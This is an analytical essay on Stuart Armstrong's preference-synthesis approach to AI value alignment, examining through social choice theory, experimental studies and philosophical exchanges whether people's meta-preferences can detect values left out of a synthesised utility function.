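Nine voters choose among three options. Four rank them A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, B, A. Under plurality voting, which counts only first choices, A wins with four votes. Under a rule that compares the options in pairs, B wins, because it beats A by five votes to four and C by seven to two.

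Now the same voters choose between the two rules. If they care only about results, those who prefer A to B vote for plurality, and those who prefer B to A vote for pairwise comparison. Pairwise comparison wins by five votes to four, whether the choice is made by plurality voting or by pairwise comparison.

In *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems* (2000), Semih Koray asked which voting rules would choose themselves whatever the voters' preferences and the rival rules. He considered rules that don't favour any option because of its name and that pick an option whenever everyone puts it first. With three or more options, the only such rules that always choose themselves are dictatorships. A dictator gets their favourite option under their own rule, so they have no reason to choose another rule.

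Within one person, the equivalent of a dictator would be a single preference that decides everything, the kind of result Armstrong designed his method to avoid. But his method needn't meet Koray's standard, which covers every possible pattern of preferences. One person has only one pattern at a time, and a less extreme rule may choose itself for that pattern, as pairwise comparison did for the nine voters. Koray's voters also care only about results, whereas someone may want to give every part of themselves a say because that seems fair, even if the result is slightly worse. And a person's preferences have different weights rather than one vote each, so designers would have to set the weights before they could combine the preferences to decide anything.

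Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson (2004) used a weaker standard in *Choosing How to Choose*, where a voting rule is self-stable if too few people would vote to replace it under the procedure for changing rules. They found that a society may have no self-stable rule if it must use the same rule for ordinary business and for changing the rules, but that a self-stable arrangement always exists if it can use a different rule for changes.

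Preference synthesis could use this separation and require stronger support for changing the method than for changing an ordinary weight. That would keep the method from shifting with every mood, but it would also make stability so easy to achieve that it would be weak evidence of quality. If a committee of five needs unanimity to change its rules, one member who likes a rule can keep it even if the other four dislike it. Similarly, one strong meta-preference might preserve a method that works against most of the person's other values.

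### Stability without completeness

A method that fully settles the regress can still leave a value out. In the case where two views converged on a weight of 0.225, friendship was on the candidate list. If it is missing from the list, both original methods give it zero weight, and so does any mixture of them. The levels then agree from the start, so checking only for convergence would not reveal the omission.

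Armstrong used the extreme case of a person with completely flat preferences in his Future of Life Institute interview to show how easy reflective equilibrium can be. Someone who is indifferent to everything has no reason to object to any method, and the function built from their preferences contains nothing that anyone could value.

Omitting a wish can even create the stability. When both of the person's wishes counted, the methods alternated and there was no fixed point. If the designers forget the second wish, "use the lowest rating" is rated 9 and "add the ratings" is rated 5. With only one rating for each method, the sum and the lowest rating are the same number, so both methods choose "use the lowest rating" and the alternation stops. Designers who tried several versions of the synthesis and kept whichever settled most easily would pick the version that omits the wish. When a calculation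 won't settle, they should therefore find out which wishes conflict and ask the person about them before simplifying anything.

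## What people say when asked how their values should be combined or corrected

Asking someone how to settle a conflict between their wishes only works if they have an opinion about it. Several research teams have asked people similar questions: whether they want their choices to obey certain rules, which compromise between competing interests is best, whether one value improves on another, and what they had overlooked. None of these studies tests Armstrong's synthesis. To test it directly, researchers would have to omit from the candidate list a value that someone clearly holds, then check whether the person's meta-preferences led anyone to restore it. The studies cover smaller parts of that idea, mostly in settings much narrower than a person's whole life.

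### Rules people want their own choices to follow

Economists have long known that people break the standard rules of rational choice, but it was less clear whether they mind doing so. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) tested this in a laboratory. Participants first reported which abstract rules they wanted their decisions to satisfy, with a financial incentive to take this seriously. They then chose between lotteries. When a choice conflicted with a rule they had endorsed, they could change the choice or withdraw their support for the rule.

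One standard rule is transitivity, which the diner with the three desserts broke by preferring each dessert to the next in a circle. Wanting to obey this rule is close to a synthesis meta-preference, because it is about how a person's choices should fit together, not what they should choose.

Most participants wanted to follow the standard rules. In their online appendix, Nielsen and Rehbeck report that 60.0% endorsed all six and only 3.6% endorsed none. (The percentages fit a sample of 110 people.) The experiment also included six control rules, and 64.5% of participants endorsed none of those, which suggests that most weren't just agreeing to anything that sounded sensible. One participant endorsed all twelve rules, and another endorsed every control and no standard rule. Participants who scored higher on understanding were more likely to endorse independence, one of the standard rules,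 and less likely to endorse its control, so some of the support for the controls probably came from confusion.

In a 2019 draft, Nielsen and Rehbeck wrote that a majority of people wanted to follow the rules and revised their lottery choices to fit them. They concluded that most violations in their sample were mistakes. In the published abstract they wrote "many individuals" instead of a majority.

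This is good evidence that people have views about how their choices should fit together and act on them. It doesn't bear on whether people hold views beyond the second level. It also gives a reason for caution about omitted values. Suppose someone prefers a sure £30 to an 80% chance of £45, but prefers a 20% chance of £45 to a 25% chance of £30. The second pair is the first with every probability divided by four, and independence requires the same choice in both.

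The person might agree that they made a mistake and take the gamble both times. But perhaps they chose the sure £30 because they would hate to lose money they could have had for certain. The lotteries are described only by sums of money and probabilities, which leave out the wish to avoid regret. If the person corrects the choice to fit the rule, the only evidence of that wish is lost. An inconsistency may be the first sign of a value that isn't on the list, so designers should ask people why they made a choice before inviting them to correct it.

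It's also unclear how much the result depends on how experimenters present the rules. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) counts only a handful of experiments on whether people see their violations as mistakes, and notes that both main approaches involve educating participants to some extent, or "preaching" to them. *The Effect of Framing on when Choices are Mistakes* describes an experiment on whether displaying the lotteries more transparently changes which choices people treat as mistakes.

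Varaine has worked on a replication of the original experiment that looks for differences between the rules. Such differences would matter for a synthesis because someone might insist on transitivity but not care about independence, and then "I want to be consistent" would be too broad an entry for their list.

### Which compromise people prefer

Rules like transitivity don't settle how much of one good to give up for another. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked people about this directly, although the interests in their study belonged to different groups and not to one person. Participants read about three equally large groups and three proposals from a local health department, and picked the best compromise. In one scenario, two of the proposals would cut the average cost of a medical visit by these amounts:

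| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal A | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Proposal B | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Option A has the larger total savings, but option B ranks higher when the savings are multiplied, a rule economists call the Nash product. This rule picks the same option as the earlier sum of logarithms, which protects every listed value.

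Moore and colleagues tested 102 American adults in each of four conditions, which differed in the charts participants saw. When the option with the highest product differed from the one with the highest sum, people without charts chose the former in 116 of 216 responses and the latter in 37. With charts, people chose the option with the highest product in 145 to 165 of 216 responses, depending on the chart. They preferred it even when the chart drew each proposal as an area, which makes proposals with larger sums look bigger. Participants also preferred the product rule to a rule based only on the worst-off group.

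The result seems reliable for people who had charts, but those without them may have struggled with the numbers. Even when both rules recommended the same option, people without charts chose it in only 56 of 132 responses, compared with about 44 expected from guessing.

Applying this to one person's values is harder. Moore and colleagues point out that the same formulas could settle a conflict within one person, such as between a craving for a burger and a concern for animals, but that the assumptions may not carry over. There is good reason to doubt that they do, because someone can believe that every group of patients deserves a fair share without believing that each of their own cravings does.

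The product also depends on where the scale starts. If every figure in the table were 1,000 higher, proposal A would have the larger product. A saving on a medical bill has an obvious zero, but a wish for company doesn't. Designers would have to choose a zero for it, and their choice could decide the result.

Even if people want the product applied to their own values, it can only protect interests that somebody has listed. Suppose the health department forgot about the first group. Proposal A would then score 101 × 101 = 10,201 and proposal B 51 × 51 = 2,601. A would win under the product, which people prefer for its fairness, just as it does under the sum, and the forgotten group would save $1.

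It is unclear how often the choice between the two rules matters. Moore and colleagues tried both on moral dilemmas, each with weighted values for and against an action. By their counts, the rules disagreed in 1,521 of 98,694 cases, which is about 1.5%, although they print the figure as 15%.

### Judging whether one value improves on another

Participants in these two experiments worked with rules and options the researchers had written. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, let people supply the values themselves. To find out which values a chatbot should follow, they recruited 500 people representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions a user might ask: one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do his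 homework, and one about the weapons rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what a good answer should take into account. If the person replied with a slogan, it asked about a choice they had made, or what someone they admired would pay attention to. It turned the answers into a "values card", a short list of things to attend to when choosing. For example, the card "Igniting Curiosity" includes moments when someone's eyes light up with interest. Almost all participants (97%) got as far as a card. The system merged cards it judged equivalent, and 95% of participants felt that the merged version represented them well.

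The next step comes closest to a meta-preference. Klingefjord and colleagues consider one value wiser than another in a given context if someone who learned to choose by the first would no longer need the second. The wiser value might clarify what the other was really about, balance it against something else that matters, or correct "an error or omission" in it.

People find it hard to compare values in the abstract, so GPT-4 wrote short stories in which a fictional person moved from one value to another. Each participant read three stories and answered "yes", "no" or "not sure" when asked whether the person had become wiser. One story went from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity", on the grounds that both were about a sense of achievement and that curiosity could be the stronger way to reach it. When a majority agreed that the person had become wiser, the researchers drew an arrow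 from the first value to the second.

The result, which they call a moral graph, had 85 values, 100 arrows and only one small loop. They ranked the values with PageRank, a method developed for web pages, which scores a value highly if arrows lead to it from other high-scoring values. This ranking gave weight to less common experience. Among 60 participants who mentioned having had or considered an abortion, the most frequent value was "Informed Autonomy". As more people took part, that value rose towards the top of the PageRank results but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes.

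So ordinary people can judge that one value improves on another, and their judgements fit together fairly well. It's much less clear that they were detecting omissions, because a "yes" could mean that the new value filled a gap or that it clarified or balanced the old one. GPT-4 also supplied the explanation of what had changed, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. Telling a second group the same story in reverse would show how much the story affects their answers.

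Both values in every story came from interviews, so the votes can only rank known values. However, a value that one person forgot to mention may be on another person's card. In a separate step, the researchers showed participants a mixture of cards and asked which would be wise to apply to their question. People chose cards written for a different question 38.3% of the time and cards written for their own 38.2% of the time, so they can evidently recognise a relevant consideration that came from elsewhere.

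This would be an easy way to extend one person's candidate list, though it wouldn't add values that everyone has missed. But the system picked the cards partly for their similarity to the value the participant had already given, so someone who had talked only about discipline would mostly see cards about related things. To look for omissions, designers should also show people cards unrelated to anything they've said.

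In the survey, about 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair position in the graph. In an appendix, Klingefjord and colleagues describe the second figure differently, as the share of people with a less wise value who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. Only the appendix's version would show people accepting a correction, since someone can think their value's position is fair without accepting that another value is better. Neither figure shows that the cards included all of the participants' values, because people can't point out the omission of a value they have forgotten.

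One published interview shows how a value can disappear even when the person mentions it. The participant began by saying that abortion would be murder because life is sacred and the baby feels pain and has a soul. After asking several questions about the participant's life, the chatbot produced a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users follow their religious beliefs. The card doesn't mention the sacredness of life or the baby's pain. The participant accepted it only for Christians, explaining that encouraging people to follow other religions would violate the participant's own religion. The chatbot replied that the process was about personal values and asked again. The participant answered "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot ended the interview with the card unchanged.

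Klingefjord and colleagues present this interview as a success because it got past a slogan to something more personal. I agree that it did, and filtering out slogans has some value when political campaigns could otherwise flood a system with them. But the participant stated a condition on their own value three times, and the card never included it. The interview failed here, not the participant's meta-preferences, because a system that invites objections has to take them into account.

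The three researchers later developed the approach with a larger group. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue for "thick models of value", which record what a value is for and how it relates to other values, whereas a utility function records only a ranking. For example, they suggest that an AI assistant should ask someone who wants to be healthy what they care about, which might be vitality and joy in moving around rather than living as long as possible. Their main evidence that people can give such information is the 2024 trial, and they say work on these models is still mostly theoretical.

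They also criticise attempts to repair preferences with meta-preferences, arguing that such repairs bring in outside standards. Franklin and colleagues made a similar argument about ideal conditions for reflection. This criticism is fair for any method that claims to be neutral, but it also applies to thick models, since somebody has to decide what counts as a value.

One of their suggestions, meant to keep out fads and manipulation, could make omissions harder to repair. Under it, a system would accept a new value only if it demonstrably improved on an existing one, for instance by correcting an omission. A value unrelated to anything on the list would have nothing to improve on. In the 2024 trial, participants drew no arrow between igniting a child's curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment, because moving from one to the other is a change of focus rather than a gain in wisdom.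 If the list had contained only curiosity, the rule could have excluded the family value.

### Considerations that come up on reflection

A prompt is sometimes enough for a person to notice what they have left out. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) tested this with 30 people from the University of Waterloo. In the first of two studies, 21 participants taught a system what they meant by "respectful" behaviour. They looked at examples of a blue character collecting apples and garbage on a small grid and explained whether its behaviour was respectful. Each of four characters owned one orchard on the grid.

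A language model then guessed which features had guided their judgements and suggested others they might consider. Participants explained why these features did or didn't matter to them, and could go back once to revise their earlier answers. Finally, they answered a question about the example on which the system was most uncertain. In the second study, nine participants went through the same process for choices about whom a self-driving car should put at risk.

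The participants then labelled 50 scenarios, and the researchers checked how well the system predicted labels it hadn't seen. They compared it with a version that used examples and explanations but no guesses or suggestions. Reflection raised accuracy from 59% to 68% in the first study and from 53% to 65% in the second, where random guessing would give about 50%. The second result is uncertain because the study had only nine participants, and the plausible range for the improvement is 4 to 27 percentage points.

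Predictions can improve just because a person who talks for longer gives the system more to work with, so the interviews afterwards are better evidence of whether anyone found a missing value. Five of the 21 participants in the first study said the system's suggestions made them reconsider their idea of respect. Seven had gone back to revise their answers, compared with one of the nine in the car study. One participant in the car study realised they needed new factors when their original ones came out equal. This gives some support for searching for omissions with examples that a person's stated values don't settle.

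However, the system may have given people these considerations instead of uncovering them. Participants labelled the scenarios after the conversation, so if a suggestion changed what they meant by respect, it would also change their labels. The system that made the suggestion would then have an advantage in predicting those labels. Researchers could test this by suggesting a feature that nobody has a reason to care about, such as the colour of the apples, and seeing how many people adopt it. If as many people adopted it as adopted the sensible suggestions, the conversation would be creating values.

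For preference synthesis, the most useful result may be how much people differed. Blair and colleagues found twelve features that participants used to judge respect, such as whether the character stayed in its own orchard. One participant used only one feature, three used seven, and only one pair of participants used the same set. A designer's list of what respect involves in this small world of apples and garbage would probably have left something out for most participants. A model trained on everyone's pooled labels did no better than guessing.

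People also couldn't put everything into words. In the car study, one participant decided several difficult cases by first instinct or "vibes". A simple neural network trained on 30 of a participant's labels reached 79% accuracy, compared with 65% for the system that had talked with them about six examples. With enough examples, a program can therefore pick up influences on people's choices that they never mention. But it can't determine whether such an influence is a value or a bias, so somebody still has to ask the person.

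### Whether the answers last

A meta-preference is of little use as a safeguard if it disappears after the interview. The most encouraging evidence comes from Nielsen and Rehbeck, whose participants often changed a choice to fit a rule they had endorsed. This suggests they held the rule more firmly than the choice, at least during the experiment. The other studies are harder to interpret. Klingefjord and colleagues report that participants left with a clearer idea of what mattered to them, but this could mean they understood their existing values better or had just formed new ones. Neither Klingefjord and colleagues nor Blair and colleagues report asking the same people again months later.

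In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) doubt that there is a fixed answer to find. They review extensive research showing that preferences shift with age, hunger, wording and earlier choices, and that measuring a preference helps create it. They conclude that designers should limit how an AI may change people over time, instead of trying to satisfy the preferences people have at one moment.

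They call these limits meta-preferences, a term they take from Franklin and colleagues. They propose five, covering harmony between a person's short-term and long-term wants, endorsement in hindsight, limits on the AI's influence, accurate beliefs, and keeping options open when the AI is unsure what the person wants. In the terms used here, these are global meta-preferences. The limit on hindsight, which they call reflective endorsement, is:

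D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is everything that happens to the person over the period, including how their preferences change, and θ_T is their preferences at the end. D measures how dissatisfied the person is then, looking back, compared with some readily available alternative. The AI may follow only plans that keep this dissatisfaction at or below the tolerance ε.

Kanwal and Tran did not test this on people. They chose the five limits themselves, describe them as one possible set, and leave open how to measure D. The framework therefore shows how designers could use a meta-preference once they had it, but it isn't evidence that people hold this one.

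The formula can also fail to protect an omitted value if the person gradually stops missing it. Suppose an AI gives someone the comfortable, lonely life for five years and asks each year how much they regret it, on a scale from 0 to 10. The answers are 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0, because the person slowly stops missing other people. The plan passes when judged from the end, because the regret has fallen to 0. Kanwal and Tran mention that designers could instead require endorsement over a longer window, and the average regret of 4 would then count against the plan.

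Their limit on influence could also catch the problem. It rules out plans that move a person's preferences too far or too fast compared with how they would have developed under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. A person who stops caring about company has changed a great deal. But the AI can measure this change only if its record of the person's preferences included company, so somebody would have to ask about it before the five years began.

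## Whether meta-preferences have gaps of their own

The main objection to using meta-preferences as a safeguard is that a person asked in advance, about company for example, may not be able to give a useful answer. Meta-preferences come from the same mind as the preferences they are supposed to check, and designers learn about both through the same kinds of questions, so both can omit the same value. Similarly, people who proofread their own letters catch slips of the pen, but someone who has always believed that "seperate" is the right spelling won't notice the error.

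A person may have no meta-preference that bears on a gap. They may hold one very confidently while knowing too little to justify it. Or they may form one only because someone asked, so its content depends on how the question was worded.

### Shared blind spots

Suppose the synthesis has omitted ten values, and a check based on meta-preferences finds 80% of those the person can put into words. If they can put all ten into words, the check finds eight and misses two. If they can put only five into words, it finds four and misses six, and even a check that found all five would miss the other five.

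Repeating the check hardly helps in the second case. With a second, independent check of the same quality, the average results would be:

| | Ten can be put into words | Five can be put into words |
|---|---|---|
| Missing after one check | 2 | 6 |
| Missing after two checks | 0.4 | 5.2 |

Designers who know only what the checks found can't tell which column applies to them. They could try to estimate the total number of values the way biologists estimate the number of fish in a pond, by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. In the right-hand column, each check finds four values, and on average 3.2 of the second four are repeats, so the estimate is 4 × 4 / 3.2 = 5. The designers would conclude that they had found nearly everything, but the estimate leaves out any values that neither check can find.

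A whole society can also share a blind spot. A commenter on *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations* imagined a world where people are happier than we are because their desires all fit together, but cannot conceive of liberty or prestige. Armstrong answered that he wants to synthesise the values people actually have, so from our point of view the change would be a loss. But if designers in that world ran the same synthesis, nobody would have meta-preferences about liberty, so the result would pass every check without including it.

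The number of values a person can express isn't fixed, though. In the chatbot study, people often recognised considerations from other people's interviews, so a list made by others may raise the number from five to seven or eight. The list will still omit any value that those people also overlooked.

### Having no view

Most people have never considered preference synthesis, and wherever they have no view on how it should work, the default applies as if they had agreed to it. For example, someone may have a faint attachment to their grandfather's grave that conflicts with a firm principle. If they have never thought about whether such an attachment should survive the conflict, the default determines what happens to the grave.

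The same problem affects the project's starting point. One commenter on Armstrong's theory was unsure about deriving a utility function from someone's preferences when that person has no meta-preference for doing so. Armstrong wants a utility function because it is stable, but a person who has never compared stability with inconsistency hasn't asked for one, so designers can't cite that person's meta-preferences as permission.

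They could ask the person to think about it now, but the answer would be an opinion formed within minutes about a subject the person had never heard of before.

### Being sure without knowing

Confidence is poor evidence that someone knows their own values. Armstrong illustrates this with a short dialogue in *Learning "known" information when the information is not actually known*. An AI asks a person what they really want, and they say money. The AI asks whether they are sure, and they say they are. If the designers have assumed that people know their true goals, the AI has no reason to ask further and sets out to maximise money.

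Armstrong would have the AI assume instead that the answer simplifies what the person had in mind at that moment, and then ask about situations in which money doesn't bring the things that usually come with it, such as having a fortune but being unable to buy anything while everyone despises you. The same approach would suit a confident meta-preference. If someone is certain that only their reasoned convictions should count, the AI could ask about a life that honours all of those convictions but in which they never see their brother again.

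In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) asked 1,261 people in the United States whether a school that was running out of water should merge with another. Some participants read the arguments on both sides, and others read only one side. Those who read one side considered their information just as adequate and were slightly more confident in their recommendation (71 out of 100, compared with 65). When some of them later read the other side, their recommendations came to resemble those of people who had read both from the start. This is encouraging for gaps that somebody else can fill, but the researchers could fill this one only because they knew what they had left out.

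People can be just as mistaken about why they want something. *Stranger than Fiction* examines everyday confabulation, in which people explain their choices by citing causes they have no good reason to believe in. Most people asked why they chose a particular nightgown are unaware of any part played by basic emotional reactions or implicit biases. Because they don't know they are unaware, they give an explanation instead of admitting ignorance, and they may become committed to it. A synthesis could turn such an explanation into a rule. For example, if someone stopped calling a friend because of embarrassment but explained that they value independence, the AI might record a wish for personal ties to count for less.

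The consequences of a meta-preference can also surprise the person who holds it. After Steiner's talk, a listener remarked that trying to become more agreeable, or more disagreeable, can change one's values in unexpected ways. People sometimes notice in time to change course, but not always. An AI that gave a high weight to someone's wish to be agreeable might remove their unpopular opinions before they had seen what the wish involved.

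Some meta-preferences prevent errors from being corrected. *conditional meta preferences* gives the example of wanting to keep believing something despite strong evidence against it, unless most of one's social group gives it up. Giving someone with this meta-preference more facts won't correct the belief.

### Views that the question creates

Armstrong's liposuction example in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* shows how wording can produce a value. A person likes bacon, wants to be slim, and has never thought about liposuction, which would let them have both and costs nothing in the example. They will come to oppose it if the first description they hear begins "lazy people can cheat by...", and to favour it if that description begins "efficient people can optimise by...".

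His method forecasts the person's later opinions and averages them. Suppose the person would give "I want to avoid liposuction" a weight of 60 under the first, unflattering description and 0 under the second. With the weights from the earlier example, 40 for bacon and 30 for slimness, an AI that arranges liposuction for a devoted bacon eater gains the 30 for slimness and loses the average weight for avoiding liposuction. If both descriptions are equally likely, that average is 30 and the two options tie. If the unflattering description has a 60% chance, the average is 36 and the AI leaves the person alone. At 40%, it is 24 and the AI books the operation.

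So the result depends on how likely the AI considers each future and on which futures it counts, a question Armstrong left unsolved. He wants the AI to count only futures in which the person forms an opinion without undue influence from the AI. These futures don't have to happen, but the AI has to estimate their probabilities, which requires assumptions about its own future behaviour. Ruling out manipulation by the AI doesn't settle the case, because the person could hear the first description from a friend and see the second in a clinic's advertisement.

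Choosing which futures to use is even harder for meta-preferences, because in most futures people never think about how to combine their own values. If someone would form a view in only one future out of a thousand, the forecast rests entirely on that future, where they have probably taken up philosophy. The forecast would then attribute to them a philosopher's preference for consistency, which tends to remove small values.

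Correcting a false belief doesn't lead to a single result either. Armstrong imagines someone who thinks that it's fine to eat pigs, because pigs have no souls, and wrong to defile the human form with liposuction, because humans do. Without the belief in souls, they could go three ways:

- they could put the capacity for complex thought and suffering in place of the soul, and stop eating pigs;
- they could decide that "defilement" makes no sense, and accept all human enhancements;
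- they could keep both opinions and call them natural and traditional, which Armstrong says often happens in real life.

Accepting all enhancements is itself a meta-preference, since it counts against the wish to avoid liposuction. Whether the person ends up with this meta-preference depends on how they happen to recover from their mistake. Armstrong thinks a suitable set of futures would let the AI work out how the person wants to correct it. This assumes the person already has a preference about that, which may not always be true.

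One response is to rely on people's first answers. Armstrong (2019), in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, thinks that in practice an AI could ask someone only one or perhaps two questions about a violin before their attitude to it changed and tainted any further answers. A commenter asked whether the original answers might be the tainted ones, which is a fair question because a first answer may be just habit. With meta-preferences, people may have no earlier attitude for their first answer to reflect.

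Designers could at least find out which answers depend on the wording by asking the same person two versions of a question, some weeks apart. They might first ask whether the person's values should follow clear principles instead of a muddle of exceptions, and later whether the person would give up things they love to make their values fit a formula. Anyone who agreed to the first might well refuse the second. If the answers conflict, the AI should record that the person has no settled view. That would be honest, but the AI would then have to fall back on the default.

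### Whose meta-preferences deserve trust?

Some people have settled but bad views about how to reason about their values. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and AI safety, pressed Armstrong on this in 2019. He worried less about William MacAskill than about the many people with "seemingly terrible meta-preferences".

Armstrong replied that in the bad cases he would give more weight to the preferences than to the meta-preferences, which would limit the damage. Suppose the preference for company has a weight of 0.6, and a meta-preference held confidently but in ignorance subtracts 0.6 and removes it. If the designers halve the influence of every meta-preference, company keeps a weight of 0.3. But the forgotten friendship, which a good meta-preference had raised from 0 to 0.3, now reaches only 0.15. Trusting meta-preferences less reduces the repair they do as much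 as the harm. To avoid this, the designers would have to distrust only the terrible ones, and they would need a standard for identifying those.

The standard can't come from the method alone. Armstrong accepts that his function will leave out a person's factual mistakes but keep their vices, so a bigot's function will include their bigotry. Because the function synthesises the bigot's own values, the omissions that trouble the bigot's neighbours are not errors in the synthesis.

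Choosing MacAskill leads to the other difficulty Wei Dai raised, that the AI would have to learn how to do philosophy from him. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Wei Dai describes philosophy as what people do with confusing questions when they have no other established method for them. An AI learning this skill would have few agreed answers to check itself against, and it would learn one person's version of the skill. According to *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, philosophers weigh their intuitions against the appeal of general principles and revise both until they fit together, but they can still differ over which kind of fit they accept.

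Armstrong saw two direct ways for an AI to find an account of how philosophy works that would satisfy MacAskill. It could run a simulated MacAskill until he believed he had found a good account, or it could search for one he would say yes to. Like any search for approval, the second method may find something persuasive rather than right. Armstrong expected his own system to do neither. He thought it would more likely produce a result whose reasons MacAskill could see, but which was less coherent than MacAskill would like and makeshift in places. Armstrong considers such a result adequate.

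This is a fair answer if the makeshift features affect only the proportions between values. But if the result lacks something MacAskill would have discovered after ten more years of thought, he can't report the loss, because he won't have discovered it by the time of the synthesis.

Wei Dai had a small hope that somebody would find an account of philosophy that most philosophically sophisticated people recognised as right, as happened with the methods of mathematics and science. Failing that, he thought the world would probably need to coordinate so that competition didn't force people to fix their values too early. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, a later interview with him, returns to whether people need such an account before they trust AIs with crucial questions about the long-run future. Another participant in the 2019 exchange doubted that waiting would remove the problem.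 This person argued that people must at some point hand control to a framework or procedure for reflection chosen in advance, and that it wasn't obvious that Armstrong's was far from the right one.

Steiner's objection applies to both philosophers and bigots. In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”*, he warned that people's statements about meta-reasoning could be disastrous if an AI implemented them. He added that if he doesn't trust an AI, more steps of meta-reasoning make him trust it even less. He wondered what amazing faculties an AI would need to extract views about meta-reasoning that improved the result. If each step had a 20% chance of introducing a serious mistake, three steps would have a 49% chance of introducing at least one. He still agreed that Armstrong's scheme needs the meta-reasoning step.

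A commenter went too far in replying that if no human can be trusted, nobody can be trusted to build the AI either, and people might as well give up. Builders can work for years, test what they make and correct one another, whereas a person answering a question about their own values may have half a minute and no second opinion. Steiner's objection is strongest against using such answers directly as rules, and is no reason to ignore them as clues to what is missing from the list.

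### A moral truth that nobody prefers

All of this assumes that a gap is something the person cares about or would come to care about. Wei Dai raised a possibility outside that definition, that moral realism is correct and the true theory is, for example, total hedonic utilitarianism. If Armstrong's method then let that theory direct only a small fraction of the universe's resources, the outcome would be terrible, even if everyone's synthesised function matched their values perfectly. Wei Dai was very uncertain about such questions and didn't want any plan to depend on one answer.

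Dale and Saad note in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that technical proposals often assume AIs should follow human preferences, while the question of which values to choose has received relatively little attention. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* concludes that a good alignment researcher should at present be confused or uncertain about the nature of values.

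Armstrong replied that he would defer to a specific moral theory if someone offered compelling reasons for it, but he thought this very unlikely. Moral realism seemed less coherent to him the more he worked on the subject, and he wanted its defenders to define their terms and start proving their claims. If strong evidence did appear, he said, designers could add the theory to the synthesis, or tell people about it and let their preferences change in response. He also noted that on some versions of realism, different moral truths apply to humans and AIs. They might also differ between people, in which case conflicting values wouldn't show that anyone was wrong.

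His most interesting reply was that he couldn't see how a morality could be true and yet people not be convinced of it. People often assume that everyone would eventually accept a true morality. If so, he asked how a synthesis of their values could fail to arrive at it.

His method could leave gaps in meta-preferences because it uses short questions, which are meant to keep long arguments out. Wei Dai said that one of the things that might persuade him of moral realism was hundreds of years of debate among philosophers in a safe environment. If a truth would convince people only after centuries, a function built this year would omit it unless they already wanted to follow it. Even then, that wish would influence the function but not dominate it.

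Some people might give that wish unlimited weight. Another commenter suggested that anyone who believes their actions matter infinitely more if realism is true has, in effect, an overriding meta-preference to act as though it is. Ordinary values could then no longer affect the sum, and the commenter warned that if realism turned out to be false, the result could be all kinds of things. Designers could cap the weight of the wish, but they would risk leaving out a moral truth. Without a cap, they risk losing everything else the person cares about. They can't use a meta-preference to determine which mistake they are making.

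### Present views about distant situations

A meta-preference that works well in someone's present life may be wrong for a life unlike it. In *models of preferences in distant situations*, Armstrong compares three judgements about a well-off person, X:

1. If X were poor, they would put spending before saving.
2. X believes that if they were poor, they would put saving before spending.
3. X believes that if they were poor, they would ask their personal accountant for advice.

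The third judgement rests on a factual mistake about poverty, so the AI can discard it. The second correctly describes X's present view, but X would abandon that view if X became poor. X doesn't hold the first now and may never hold it, which counts against treating it as the real preference. Its content could also depend on whether medical bills, alcoholism or one dubious investment had made X poor, so an AI that planned to follow it could influence it by choosing how X becomes poor.

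Using the present view also has a drawback. Suppose X's function requires them to save 30% of their income, and X later has £1,000 a month and spends £900 of it on rent and food. Saving £300 leaves too little to live on, and X may resent the earlier self who set the rule. Armstrong expects a robust synthesis to reach an acceptable outcome whichever judgement it favours. Here it probably would, because X's wish not to go hungry is also in the function and would outweigh the wish to save. But this works only if the function includes that other value. If poverty would have led X to care about something new, such as keeping a little money back to treat a friend, the function would not protect it.

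Armstrong suggests that the person might agree to freeze their preferences, with partial guidance from the AI. That would end the conflict between their current and former selves, but it would also freeze every blind spot they had when they agreed.

Some meta-preferences allow for changes that the person doesn't predict. *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction* mentions the wish to be able to follow different tastes at different times, which would let someone have oranges tomorrow even if they wrongly expect to want apples. A commenter strongly suspected that such meta-preferences are critical for extending people's values correctly, and that a fair bit of the real inconsistency will be found in them.

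New situations can also make the meaning of a meta-preference unclear. Armstrong said on AXRP that when the constant speed of light broke Newton's concepts, physicists didn't have many ways to rework them, but that other concepts can be reworked in several ways. "My later self may overrule me" is clear enough today, but if the person could make a thousand copies of themselves, "my later self" could mean any one copy, a majority of them, or only the one that stayed at home. A distant future doesn't necessarily create this ambiguity. Armstrong describes a future with spaceships and unchanged morality as "today's world—with lasers!", and most meta-preferences would still make sense there. For the ambiguous cases, he relies on his mild penalty on unfamiliar situations.

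### The designers' own meta-preferences

Somebody else has to settle whatever the person leaves open. In his exchange with the commenter, Steiner pointed out that a set of examples doesn't determine how to generalize beyond them. That information has to come entirely from the model and the training procedure, and designers choose both. Armstrong makes a similar point about extreme situations, where data about someone's preferences is sparse and unreliable, so the assumptions built into the model tend to dominate the result.

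Suppose, for example, that the designers give their default the same influence as ten answers from the person. On a subject where the person has given 90 answers, such as food or family, the default supplies 10% of the result. If the person has answered only two questions about how to combine their values, it supplies 83%. The person therefore has the least control over how their values are combined, where one decision affects the most values.

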